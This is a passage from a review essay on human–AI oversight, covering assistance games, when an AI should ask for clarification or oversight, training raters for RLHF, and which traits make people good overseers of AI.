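Giving the robot a better model of people did not solve the problem either. A model that predicts behaviour well can still be bad for working out goals if it is most accurate about actions that already reveal the goal and least accurate about ambiguous ones. Milli and Dragan suggest building robots that are easier to teach instead of robots that infer more from what people do.

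Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, argue that a literal robot can be impossible to correct. In their example, a human and a robot are building one of two shapes and have two blocks left. The human places one, then the robot places the other. Shape A needs both blocks at the side. Shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The robot knows that one person in five wants shape A. Someone who wants A puts a block at the side. A literal robot reasons that a person who wanted B would have done the same half the time, so it raises the probability of A from 20% to only 33%. It then puts the last block on top, which completes B. Starting on top would have made the robot certain of B, so no first move gets the human shape A.

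A pragmatic robot infers that a person who wanted B would have started on top, because that makes the goal obvious. So a block at the side must mean A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved that one round of this reasoning gives the best possible result in any game where each goal has its own signal and the human loses nothing by signalling. The proof assumes a perfectly rational human, who acts on even the smallest benefit from signalling.

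They also argue that pragmatic robots give people more control over the outcome even if the robot's model of them is inaccurate. The block example does not fully support this. With the same one in five, the chance of building the right shape is:

| | Literal human | Pedagogic human |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 80% | 80% |
| Pragmatic robot | 60% | 100% |

A literal human who wants B starts at the side half the time, and the pragmatic robot then builds A. The person who wants A is better off with the pragmatic robot, but the people who want B can be worse off, and there are more of them. In this example, the pragmatic robot does better overall only if more than half of the people teach.

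This suggests, though only by inference, that consistency matters when choosing overseers for an AI that interprets their actions as teaching. An organisation that could recruit only people who signal in the expected way, or train people to do so, would get the 100%. An organisation with a mixed group might do better with an AI that interprets everyone's actions literally.

### From four recipes to 10⁴⁰⁰ houses

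General team planning is NEXP-complete, but assistance games are easier because θ is the only thing that one member knows and the other doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the robot can act optimally using only the current state and its probabilities for θ, without remembering how it arrived at them. A single planner can then choose for both members. But at each step, this planner must consider every rule that assigns a human action to each possible goal, and there are soon too many to search.

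*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) shows that once the planner has fixed how the robot would respond to each human action, it can calculate the human's best action for each goal directly. The method also works for people who make mistakes, provided that their choices depend on how good each action is. In the larger games that this method made solvable, the human sometimes chose an otherwise inferior action because it signalled their goal better, and the team earned a higher reward as a result.

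These games were still tiny. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) moved to the video game Minecraft, where an assistant that can't see the plan helps a person build a house. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, while earlier studies had fewer than 20 possible goals. The system trains a neural network to predict the plan and the person's next actions, then uses these predictions to search for helpful moves.

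Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models for training the assistant. Assistants trained with models of people as rational or Boltzmann-rational did worst. The best models imitated recordings of five real players and added some planning. Sixteen people then built the same house alone, with the new assistant, with one that had learned by imitating a human helper, and with an expert human. They rated the new assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, the imitation-trained one 1.7 and the expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the new assistant than alone. Participants were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When someone broke one or two wrongly placed blocks, it removed others like them. An overseer's correction can therefore fix many more errors than the one it targets, if the AI understands what the correction implies.

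For language models, the practical question is often whether to ask the user what they meant. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, designed an assistant that treats this as a move in an assistance game:

1. It lists several things the user might want and weights them by how well they fit the conversation.
2. For each question it might ask, it simulates the user's likely answers and estimates how good its best action would be after each one.
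3. It subtracts the cost of asking, and asks only if the result is better than acting at once.

On a test of household tasks, this assistant satisfied 56% to 59% of the user's preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. When users could easily correct it afterwards, it often saw no benefit in asking, since a correction would give it the same information. Language models played the users, so the study does not show how well real people answer questions or correct mistakes. But it suggests that the right number of questions depends on the overseer. An AI can safely ask fewer questions of someone who reliably notices and corrects its mistakes.

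### When the AI knows something the overseer does not

In all these games, the human has the private information. Overseers of AI agents often face the reverse, because an agent may have read thousands of lines of code that the overseer has never seen. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) describes a simple way for the two to interact. The AI proposes an action and chooses to *play* (go ahead) or to *ask*. The human chooses to *trust* or to *oversee*, but can step in only if the AI asks, so safety depends on the AI's willingness to ask.

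*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) adds private information on both sides. The AI does not know exactly what the human values, and the human does not know how good the AI's proposal is. In Tong's main example, a warehouse robot proposes to take an item quickly from a high shelf. Its sensors can detect whether the shelf is sound, but the operator on the floor can't see this. If the shelf is sound, the retrieval is worth +430 on average. If a bracket is about to give way, the stack will probably topple, and the retrieval is worth −840. Halting the robot is worth 0. A request for oversight reduces the payoff by 100, and stepping in does not reduce it further.

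Both sides know that there is a 30% chance of a bad shelf. The operator therefore expects the retrieval to be worth

0.70 × 430 − 0.30 × 840 = +49

and lets it go ahead. If she treats a request as a mere formality, she will make the same calculation when the robot asks, and trust it again. The robot can predict this, so it saves the 100 and doesn't ask. When the shelf is bad, the robot knows it, the operator would have wanted to stop, and the stack still comes down.

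Now suppose the robot asks only when the shelf is bad, and the operator knows this. When it asks, she can infer that the retrieval is worth −840, so she halts it.

| | Shelf sound (70%) | Shelf bad (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator ignores requests, robot never asks | +430 | −840 | +49 |
| Operator reads requests as warnings | +430 | −100 | +271 |

For this operator the gain is 222. But the robot assigns a 50% probability to working for a different operator, one who would not mind the retrieval even with a bad shelf. With that second operator, asking loses 100 whenever the shelf is bad, or 30 on average. The team's expected gain is therefore 0.5 × 222 − 0.5 × 30 = 96.

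Tong proved that if the operator reads requests as warnings, the rarity of bad shelves does not affect whether asking is worthwhile. Rarity reduces the benefit and the cost of asking equally, because the robot asks only about bad shelves. With these numbers, asking is worthwhile if there is at least a 12% chance that the operator would be harmed. If the operator ignores the meaning of a request, the chance of a bad shelf must also exceed 34%, because she expects the retrieval to lose money only above that level. Tong calls the cases where asking is worthwhile only with the first kind of operator a "slab" of avoidable harm. The example, with its 30% chance of a bad shelf, is just inside it.

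Solo accuracy can be a poor predictor of an overseer's value here. In an extension of the example, an operator wrongly believes that 35% of shelves are bad. She expects the retrieval to be worth −14.5, so she halts the robot whenever it asks. If the robot can predict this, it will ask only about the bad shelves, and she will do as well as the operator who understands the warnings. She estimates the risk less accurately than the operator who expects +49, but she contributes more to the joint system's performance.

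Warnings must also be rare. Suppose the robot sometimes asks about sound shelves too, and the operator always halts it when a bad one would harm her. Each needless request then loses the team 100 and may stop a retrieval worth 430. The team's gain of 96 disappears once the robot asks about 44% of the sound shelves.

Over repeated rounds, even an operator who ignores requests can learn. If the shelf is bad, nine out of ten retrievals end with a toppled stack or a dropped item. This never happens with a sound shelf, so she will usually find out from the first accident. The robot could instead ask every time. In this version, she ignores the first request but then updates her beliefs and takes the next one seriously. Tong proved that always asking is better than never asking if the chance that the operator would be harmed is above 12% divided by the weight that the team gives to the next round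 relative to the current one. With a weight of 0.9, the threshold is about 13%. Tong did not compare always asking with learning from accidents, and the best policy over many rounds is still unknown.

### Choosing overseers who can read the AI

The operator who expects +49 judges the proposal correctly, given what she can see. She would pass a solo test of approving or rejecting proposals, and more practice at judging shelves from the floor would not help her. The difference between 49 and 271 comes entirely from how she interprets the robot's request. This suggests that skill at reading an AI's signals can matter more than skill at judging its proposals alone, at least where the AI can inspect things the overseer can't. Tong gives the example of a non-technical chief executive supervising a coding agent, where only the agent has noticed that its change would expose a hidden bug in the login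 system.

This conclusion comes from a model with invented numbers, and no experiment with real overseers supports it. It also depends on the AI sharing the overseer's goal and asking when it should. Ordinary judgement would matter more where overseers can check a proposal themselves, or where an AI's requests have little to do with danger.

An organisation testing for this skill would need to show candidates the AI's requests as well as its proposals. Some requests should be unnecessary. Otherwise, a candidate who halts the AI every time it asks would score the same as one who has learned which requests to heed.

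## Can people be trained to be more informative to an AI?

An organisation that can't find overseers who already read and teach an AI well may be able to train some. How much training could add depends partly on how well people teach without it.

### Teaching without training

In research described in *Pedagogical learning* (Ouyang and Frank, 2017), people who knew they were teaching chose helpful examples rather than random ones, and these examples worked best when the learner knew why they had been chosen. *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (Chuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports that earlier work by Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths showed that people can teach a range of simple concepts almost as well as possible.

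However, people can teach a machine badly even when the concept is simple. Suppose someone has to teach a program where on a line "no" changes to "yes". The program puts the boundary between the highest "no" and the lowest "yes" it has seen, so the best lesson is two examples, one just on each side of the boundary. In an experiment with this task, most people started at the two ends of the line and nobody started at the boundary (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2014, *Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners*). Going from easy cases to hard ones may suit a human pupil, but this program learns little from the easy ones.

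People also struggle when a lesson takes several steps. Chuang and colleagues had 305 people train virtual dogs to walk home along a row of four tiles, with the door at one end. After each move, the participant rewarded or punished the dog with a slider, and could see what it had learned so far. The dog started on the tile next to the door and returned there whenever it got home. To teach it about the other tiles, a participant had to make it walk away from the door, and later undo that lesson. The best strategy the researchers could compute always succeeded, in 11 steps on average. Participants succeeded in only 28% to 56% of sessions, depending on how the dog learned, and needed 17 to 19 steps when they did.

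Participants did best with dogs that cared only about immediate rewards (56%) and worst with dogs that valued future rewards almost as highly as immediate ones (28%). The researchers proved that an ideal teacher would find all the dogs equally easy, so they attribute the differences to what people assume about learners. A developer could therefore get better teaching by choosing an algorithm that learns the way people expect. The alternative is to keep the algorithm and instruct the people.

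### Telling teachers what the learner needs

Cakmak and Thomaz tried this in four online experiments with learning programs far simpler than today's AI systems. In the first, 160 people taught a program to recognise a type of cartoon face. Each face had 8 or 16 features, and each feature had two possible values. An angry face, for example, was any face with raised outer brows and a downturned mouth. Half of the participants got no advice, only the prospect of extra pay for the best teacher. The other half got instructions like these:

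1. Show an angry face.
2. Reverse every feature that doesn't matter, and show the result, which is still an angry face.
3. Now reverse one feature that does matter, and show the result, which is not an angry face.
4. Put that feature back, and do the same with the next one that matters.

After step 2, the program has two examples of angry faces that share only their brows and mouth, so it can rule out all the other features. Steps 3 and 4 show that the brows and the mouth are both necessary. The 16 features allow 65,536 different faces, but these four examples are enough to identify the rule.

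Cakmak and Thomaz compared the groups after as many examples as the ideal lesson needed. The program answered only when certain, so its accuracy started at zero. By that point it classified 39% of all faces correctly if its teacher had no advice and 82% if its teacher had the instructions, a gap of more than one standard deviation. Without advice, 17 of 80 teachers eventually gave enough examples to identify the rule, only one of them in the fewest possible. With instructions, 41 of 80 did, 17 of them in the fewest possible. Teachers without advice often changed the irrelevant features one at a time. This would help a person, who might lose track if everything changed at once, but it uses more examples than a program needs.

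The instructions were harder to follow than people realised. Of the 80 who received them, 57 reported no problems, but only 17 followed them perfectly. An organisation that trains overseers should therefore check what they do afterwards, not just ask whether they understood.

The other experiments tested a looser rule of thumb, which was to vary the positive examples as much as possible and choose negative ones that are almost positive. Forty people used it to teach faces. They did better than those without advice but worse than those with step-by-step instructions, mainly because they didn't know how many examples to give. In another experiment, 40 people taught a program to tell polar bears from other animals. Those who knew the rule of thumb were ahead after five examples, but both groups' programs ended up almost perfect. When another 40 people taught a program to recognise the Greek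 letter alpha, drawn with a mouse, the rule of thumb produced a more accurate program even at the end.

All four experiments measured how well the AI learned, which is what matters for a rater, but they didn't require participants to make difficult judgements. The researchers told participants what to teach, and in the face experiments the software added the correct label. The guidance changed only how people passed on something they already knew.

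### Teaching raters the rule that the algorithm assumes

Raters now usually compare options that someone else has chosen, so they have less freedom to pick good examples. They can still mislead an AI by comparing the options in a different way from the one its algorithm assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, studied this with a delivery van that loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin, and earns 50 at its destination. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training an AI on people's ratings.)

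Suppose a rater compares two routes that both start six moves from the destination. On the first, the van makes three moves towards the destination and scores −3. On the second, it makes three moves away but picks up two coins, and scores −1.

| | Score so far | Best possible final score |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the destination | −3 | −3 − 3 + 50 = 44 |
| Away, with two coins | −1 | −1 − 9 + 50 = 40 |

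Most algorithms assume that people prefer the route with the higher *score so far*. A rater who looks at the *best possible final score* will choose the other route, and the algorithm may then learn that coins are bad. The difference matters mainly for AI agents that act over many steps, since the two rules usually lead to the same choice when a rater judges a single answer from a language model.

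Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried several ways of getting people to follow one rule or the other. The table shows how many of the participants' choices fit the intended rule, compared with a control group's.

| Intervention | People per group | Score so far | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the relevant score for each route | 39–43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Teach the rule | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
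| Teach the rule in one game, collect ratings in another | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Change only the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

In practice, developers can't show raters the scores, because a developer who knew them would not need raters, but they could teach raters to calculate them. Participants learned to calculate the relevant score, practised on pairs of routes with feedback, and then rated 50 new pairs. But the best final score takes more effort to calculate, and people who had to learn it and then a second game found it harder to concentrate. This may be why the lesson did not carry over.

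The researchers also trained an AI on each group's choices and checked how often it learned to drive nearly as well as possible. Teaching people to use the best final score helped. Teaching them to use the score so far made the AI's results worse, although their choices fit the algorithm's assumption much better than before. This happened at least partly because the randomly generated routes left out comparisons the algorithm needed, such as one between a route that reaches the destination and one that doesn't. Training raters can't make up for a poor choice of questions. When the researchers added 50 artificial comparisons of the missing kind, the AI did better with every group's data.

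When people learned the rule in one game and rated routes in another, the AI learned better under both rules, even though their choices fit the best final score no better than the control group's did. This result is hard to interpret because each group had only ten people, and the significance tests count the hundreds of separate choices those few people made. The researchers also excluded many participants for inattention or poor understanding of the game, including 33 of the 60 in the experiment that changed only the question.

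### Teaching people when to rely on the AI

Training can also help overseers decide when to accept an AI's answer. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2022) argue in *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* that people delegate badly to AI because they judge their own knowledge poorly. Pinski (2024) reports in *Artificial Intelligence Literacy* that, in Fügener's research on classifying photographs, joint accuracy was 87% when the AI chose which photographs to pass to a person and 74% when the person chose which to pass to the AI. Only the first arrangement did better than the AI alone.

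One remedy is to tell people where the AI is strong and weak. Before *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023), the team's 2022 study let people work this out for themselves. Participants looked at groups of cases where the AI did especially well or badly and described what the cases had in common. Only half described them accurately. Those participants later performed significantly better than the rest, though this may be because they were more attentive.

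In 2023 the researchers automated the descriptions:

1. They record how people decide without the AI, and when they rely on it if they have it.
2. An algorithm searches for groups of similar cases where people rely on the AI too much or too little.
3. A language model describes each group in words, then refines the description with the help of counterexamples.
4. New users learn these descriptions before they start work.

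The second step matters because a lesson is useful only if it changes what people do. Suppose that in foggy pictures the AI is right 85% of the time and people are right 60% of the time, and that people accept the AI's answer in a random half of cases. They will be right 72.5% of the time, and learning to trust the AI in fog could raise this to 85%. If they already trusted it in fog, the lesson would not improve their accuracy.

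When people had to spot traffic lights in noisy images, this training raised joint accuracy by 5.2% compared with no training. It had no effect on multiple-choice questions, where showing people recommendations about when to rely on the AI, without the training, made their results worse. Knowing an AI's strengths and weaknesses can therefore help, but an organisation would have to test the training on its own task.

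Pinski, Adam and Benlian (2023), in *AI Knowledge*, used much simpler training. Their 111 participants classified eight photographs and could hand any of them to an AI. Before starting, 56 of them read a short text about what humans and AI do well and badly in this kind of task, and summarised it in their own words. This trained group delegated 62% of the photographs, and the control group delegated 48%. Across both groups, people who delegated more also scored higher. On the fitted line, someone who delegated everything scores about 21 percentage points higher than someone who delegated nothing.

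This doesn't show that training taught people to delegate the right cases. The researchers had picked the eight photographs because people found them hard (participants' own answers were right only 28% of the time), so delegating more could raise accuracy even if people chose which photographs to delegate at random. The researchers did not directly test whether the trained group was more accurate. If the fitted line describes the effect of delegating, delegating 14 percentage points more would raise accuracy by only about 3 points.

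Pinski and colleagues also conclude that training brought people's decisions closer to their own views of whether a human or an AI suited the task. The published figures barely support this. The coefficient linking delegation to a photograph's suitability for the AI was 0.085 without training and 0.101 with it, both with standard errors above 0.05. Training also reduced people's intention to keep using AI by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale.

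### Knowledge, expression and reliance

These studies trained people either to express what they know in a more useful form or to rely on the AI at better times. Ordinary professional training tries to add to what a person knows. It can work, as when raters in a fact-checking experiment improved with practice, but a higher solo score doesn't guarantee a better joint result. For example, a course that corrected all 21 of overseer B's mistakes on the cases where the AI is sure would raise B's solo score from 75 to 96 but leave the joint score at 96, because the AI decides those cases. Correcting just two of B's four mistakes on the unsure cases would raise the joint score to 98.

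The table shows what the training changed in each study and what the researchers measured.

| Study | What training changed | AI's learning | Joint result | Person's own performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cakmak and Thomaz | Expression | Yes | No | No |
| Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues | Expression | Yes | No | Fit to the intended rule |
| Mozannar and colleagues | Reliance | No | Yes | Used to design the training |
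| Pinski and colleagues | Reliance | No | Yes, but with no direct test of training | Yes |

People who are better at judging when to rely on an AI make better decisions, but they do not necessarily give the AI more information. If an overseer accepts the AI's answer because the AI is usually right on such cases, the AI learns almost nothing from that acceptance about whether this answer is right. An organisation that wants its AI to keep learning may therefore need overseers to judge some cases before they see the AI's answer.

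### Does training replace the rater's judgement?

Teaching raters to fit an algorithm could mean that the AI learns the designer's judgement instead of theirs. In the van experiment, people who had learned to use the score so far were asked which path had the highest score so far, instead of the control group's question, "Which path do you prefer?" They could answer by arithmetic alone. When asked how often they agreed that the path with the higher score was better, they averaged 4.2 on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (always), so many were apparently applying a rule they only half believed in. People who had learned to use the best final score averaged 6.3, but that rule was already closer to how untrained people chose, so the training had less of their own judgement to override.

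Teaching raters a shared rule can also lead them to make the same mistakes. If five raters are each right 70% of the time and make independent errors, their majority is right 84% of the time. If training raises each rater to 80% but they all make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80% of the time, so the group gets worse even though each rater improves. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues mainly compared raters' choices with the intended rule, not with each other, so their results don't show whether this happened. The results also can't show whether training overrides people's values, because the researchers had told everyone what coins, moves and destinations were worth.

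Some instructions, such as Cakmak and Thomaz's, avoid the problem by specifying the form of an answer and leaving its content to the person. Their guidance depends on the learning program, not on what someone wants to teach, so the steps for an angry face don't define anger and also worked for a face called Humpty Dumpty. People who used the rule of thumb still drew on their own ideas. Several chose a picture of a panda because pandas are easy to confuse with polar bears, although the program compared only colours and the two were not especially similar in colour.

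The experiment that changed only the wording of the question is closer to what raters do. Some participants said which path had "better immediate outcomes" and others said which reflected "better decision-making". Neither group learned a formula or practised giving the right answer. The AI learned better from each group than from people who said which path they preferred, although only the question about immediate outcomes significantly changed how people chose.

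But a question can also steer the answer. In the van example, a rater could sincerely pick the route with the coins when asked which has better immediate outcomes, and the other route when asked which reflects better decision-making. The effect is also hard to predict. In a version of the game with random events, the researchers asked ten people which path they would "prefer to start with", hoping that they would consider both the points earned and where the van ended up. Their choices moved significantly towards a different rule, which judges the quality of each decision regardless of luck, but not significantly towards the intended one. A developer would need to test a new question on people whose goals are known before relying on it.

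Raters who get no training may not report their own preferences either. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which people changed their answers when they believed an AI would learn from those answers. They did this to teach the AI the norms they wanted it to have, sometimes answering against their own judgement. Raters also interpret instructions such as "prefer the more helpful answer" differently.

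Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest using more than one question, so that the AI can combine the answers. People asked about outcomes will say that winning a lottery is better than losing it, but if asked about decisions, they may say that buying a ticket was a mistake. An AI that knows which question each person answered can learn both things. If everyone were trained to follow one rule, it would miss one of them. The researchers have not yet tested this.

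## What kind of person works well with an AI?

Training helps only the people an organisation has already chosen. Several groups of researchers have looked for traits that could guide the choice itself, but most ask who gains the most from working with an AI, not who contributes the most to the joint system. Suppose an AI alone is right 70% of the time. Ann is right 50% of the time alone and 75% with the AI, while Bea is right 80% alone and 85% with the AI. Ann gains 25 percentage points and Bea only 5, but Bea's joint contribution, the improvement over the AI alone, is 15 points and Ann's is 5. If all candidates work with the same AI, the person with the best joint result also has the highest joint contribution, even if the AI helped them very little.

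### People who lift a team

A human team's score doesn't show which member deserves the credit, so Weidmann and Deming (2021), in *Team Players*, moved people between teams at random. They first tested each person alone on three kinds of task: guessing the highest point of an unknown function, completing patterns of shapes, and memorising words, pictures and stories. Each person then joined up to four different teams of three, which did similar tasks.

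Weidmann and Deming predicted each team's score from its members' solo scores, then recorded how far the team beat or missed the prediction. Suppose someone joins four teams, which beat their predictions by 4, 2, 5 and 3 points. One result might be luck, or good chemistry between particular people. But the teammates change each time, so an average of 3.5 suggests that this person is the cause. Weidmann and Deming call such people *team players*.

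Across 343 teams and 255 people, being one standard deviation better as a team player raised a team's score by 0.13 standard deviations, about 65% of the effect of the same difference in task skill. If nobody were a better team player than anyone else, an effect this large would appear only 2.6% of the time. But seeing a person in four teams is not enough to reliably tell whether they are a good team player. Teams with higher average team-player scores also did better on a new code-breaking task, though the difference was not statistically significant.

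Only scores on the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, in which people look at photographs of eyes and choose which of four emotions each one expresses, predicted who was a team player. The correlation was just 0.16. After Weidmann and Deming allowed for skill at the tasks, IQ, education, age, gender and personality made no difference.

It is uncertain how much of this carries over to an AI partner, which needs no encouragement and has no facial expressions to read. The evidence suggests that team players help by getting their teammates to try harder. In the shapes task, 5% of teams with a strong team player finished early, compared with 13% of the others, and teams that finished early scored lower. People also memorised more when their teammates had done well on the eyes test, even though each person was memorising different material.

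### Skill alone and skill with an AI

Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, looked for a similar ability in people who work with a chatbot. They used data that Chang, Anderson and Hofman had collected for the ChatBench benchmark, where 667 people answered questions from a pool of 396 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each person answered at least three questions alone, then others with the help of a randomly assigned AI, either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Meta's much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. People alone were right 55.5% of the time, GPT-4o alone 71% and Llama alone 39%.

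Different people got different questions, so raw scores would mix up a person's skill with the difficulty of what they were asked. Riedl and Weidmann therefore used item response theory, a method from exam design in which the chance *p* of a right answer depends on ability minus difficulty:

- alone: ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = θ − β
- with the AI: ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = κ − (β + γ)

Here θ is the person's ability alone, κ is their ability with the AI, β is how hard the question is for people alone, and γ is how much that difficulty changes when people have the AI. Working alone, someone with θ = 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question with β = 0 and a 50% chance with β = 1. The method estimates all these numbers together and pulls extreme estimates towards the average, since three solo answers are weak evidence about any one person.

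A model with two abilities per person predicted answers clearly better than a model with one, which is evidence that working with an AI takes a separate skill. The correlation between the two abilities, θ and κ, was 0.34, with a 95% interval from 0.15 to 0.54. Among people who had answered six questions alone, it was 0.64, which is probably closer to the truth because six answers measure solo ability better than three.

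A recruiter who picks the better of two random candidates on a perfect solo test will also pick the one who is better with the AI 61% of the time if the correlation between solo ability and ability with the AI is 0.34, and 72% of the time if it is 0.64. These percentages assume that abilities follow a bell curve. A coin toss would be right 50% of the time.

On average, GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points and Llama raised it by 16. (Riedl and Weidmann's earlier estimates, from 2025, were 29 and 23 points.) People with GPT-4o also did better than GPT-4o alone, so the joint system showed complementarity. Weaker people gained the most, but the people who were best alone still tended to do best with the AI. The variance in ability shrank by about 59%, partly because strong people had little room to improve on a multiple-choice test.

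A more detailed version of the model separates out the part of joint ability that is unrelated to solo ability. One standard deviation of this skill added 0.65 on the model's scale, enough to raise a 75% chance of a right answer to 85%. A unit of solo ability added less than half as much with the AI as without it.

People did more than copy the AI's answers. Riedl and Weidmann looked at cases where a person had written down an answer before seeing the AI's help, and either the person or the AI was right, but not both. They added the share of their own right answers that people kept to the share of right AI answers that people adopted. Someone who chose without any idea of who was right would score a total of 1.00, and the participants scored 1.47. They also improved on questions that the AI by itself got wrong at least half the time, by about as much as going from 40% to 60%. However, the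 AI could sometimes have supplied the right answer to these questions too.

Solo skill did not protect people from being misled by the AI. In simulations from the fitted model, people who would have been right alone were wrong about 15% of the time with GPT-4o and 21% with Llama. These rates were nearly the same for the weakest and strongest thirds of people.

### Working out what the AI knows

Riedl and Weidmann suspected the extra skill was related to *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what someone else knows, believes or wants. To measure it, they had the language model GPT-4.1 read each person's messages to the AI and score them from 0 to 5. People scored high if, for example, they supplied context the AI lacked, explained how much they already knew, or challenged an answer that looked wrong. They scored lower if they asked the AI to "answer this question" without including the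 question.

People with higher scores did better with the AI, while the link between their scores and their solo results was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The difference between the two links, which is what matters here, was 0.65. Its interval, from 0.02 to 1.26, barely excludes zero, and under looser statistical assumptions it includes zero. The result was stronger (1.53, with an interval from 0.48 to 2.57) for a narrower score that left out signs of politeness, such as greetings.

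The AI's responses were also better on questions where a person showed more perspective-taking than they usually did. A fixed trait, such as long experience with chatbots, can't explain these changes between questions. Solo ability did not predict the quality of the responses. However, GPT-4.1 rated both the messages and the responses, so its preferences may have influenced both sets of ratings. A message with the right context should also get a better response whatever its writer was thinking. Riedl and Weidmann acknowledge that they cannot show perspective-taking causes the better results.

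A recruiter would have trouble scoring this trait. Thirty-two people rated 120 of the conversations, and the reliability of a single rater was only 0.13 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Averaging over several raters raised it to 0.83. The participants took no separate test, such as the eyes test, so the study doesn't show whether a score obtained before hiring would predict anything.

### From answering questions to overseeing

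An overseer often has to accept or reject a finished output without being able to discuss it first. Riedl and Weidmann tried their method on a 2021 experiment that comes closer to this situation, in which 1,621 people judged the tone of reviews or answered questions from a law school admission test. Most of them saw an AI's answer, usually with an explanation, but could not reply to it. On average, people with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. But on all 23 questions that the AI got wrong, people did worse with its advice than without it.

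The participants differed widely in how much they deferred to the AI. Whether deference is a good trait in an overseer depends on the AI.

| | Right when the AI is right | Right when the AI is wrong | Overall, if the AI is right 84% of the time | Overall, if it is right 65% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting overseer | 95% | 50% | 88% | 79% |
| Sceptical overseer | 88% | 75% | 86% | 83% |

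The trusting overseer is the better choice with the first AI and the worse one with the second.

GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B date from 2024, and current models would get almost all of these exam questions right. Riedl and Weidmann expect stronger AI to make collaborative skill more valuable, because in their data it helped more on questions the AI was good at. But they compared questions, not generations of AI. If an AI is right 99% of the time, no partner can raise accuracy by more than one percentage point. The skill could still matter on harder work, where today's systems fail.

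### Knowing how good you are

An overseer who has to choose between their own answer and the AI's needs to know how far to trust each. Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, tested this with 732 people, who looked at 160 photographs of faces and gave the probability that each person was over 21. About two thirds of the participants saw an AI's estimate for half of the photographs. The researchers used the other half to measure two traits:

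- *ability*, or how often the person's judgement was right;
- *calibration*, or how close the person's average confidence was to that figure.

Someone who is 90% sure on average but right only 70% of the time is overconfident by 20 points. Nearly 80% of the participants were overconfident, and average confidence exceeded accuracy by 10.6 points.

Overconfidence leads to worse decisions when the person and the AI disagree. Suppose the AI gives an 80% chance that someone in a photograph is over 21, and a participant with independent evidence thinks they aren't. If the participant is right 70% of the time on such photographs, the AI's answer has a 63% chance of being right, so the participant should switch to it. A participant who has the same record but believes it is 90% will put the AI's chance at 31% and keep their own answer, which will be wrong 63% of the time. In the experiment, more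 confident people did worse mainly where the AI was right, and less confident people did worse mainly where it was wrong.

The AI raised average accuracy from 65.5% to 72.4%. People with low ability and good calibration gained the most, nearly 10 points. An organisation choosing overseers would care more about final accuracy than about the gain, and the same regression gives final accuracy too. The table shows the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, associated with being one standard deviation higher in each trait when the other two stay the same.

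| | Without the AI | With the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | +3.6 | +1.8 |
| Calibration | +0.1 | +1.5 |
| IQ | +1.2 | +0.2 |

Calibration barely helps people who work alone, but it helps people who work with the AI nearly as much as ability does. A test that only counts right answers would not measure calibration. IQ adds almost no information once the recruiter knows a candidate's calibration and ability.

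However, few of these people would have been worth hiring to oversee this AI. The AI was more accurate than about 94% of people working alone, and 68% of those who saw its estimates did worse than if they had copied them.

The measure of calibration also doesn't capture whether a person can tell which of their answers are wrong, which an overseer needs to know to defer to the AI on exactly those cases. Someone who is 75% sure of every answer, and right 75% of the time, gets a perfect score but has no idea which answers are wrong.

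Caplin and colleagues cite earlier studies in which training improved calibration, in some cases in less than an hour. Organisations may therefore be able to teach calibration instead of selecting for it.

### Which radiologists gain from AI?

Guessing ages takes no expertise. The best evidence on experts comes from an experiment in which radiologists estimated the probability of various findings on chest X-rays, with and without an AI's predictions. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports that the predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, although the AI was more accurate than about three quarters of them. The radiologists did perform better when they had contextual information that the AI lacked, such as the patient's clinical history.

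The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own evidence. Suppose a radiologist and an AI each put the chance of pneumonia at 80%, based entirely on the same shadow. The combined chance is still 80%. If their evidence were independent, and the odds were even to begin with, it would be 94%. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, it is usually best to give a case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI assistance.

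The AI's effect on individual radiologists varied widely around the average. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, studied 140 participants from the same experiment. They measured error as the difference between a radiologist's probability and an expert panel's, on a scale from 0 to 100. At the extremes, the AI increased one radiologist's error by 1.3 points and reduced another's by 1.4.

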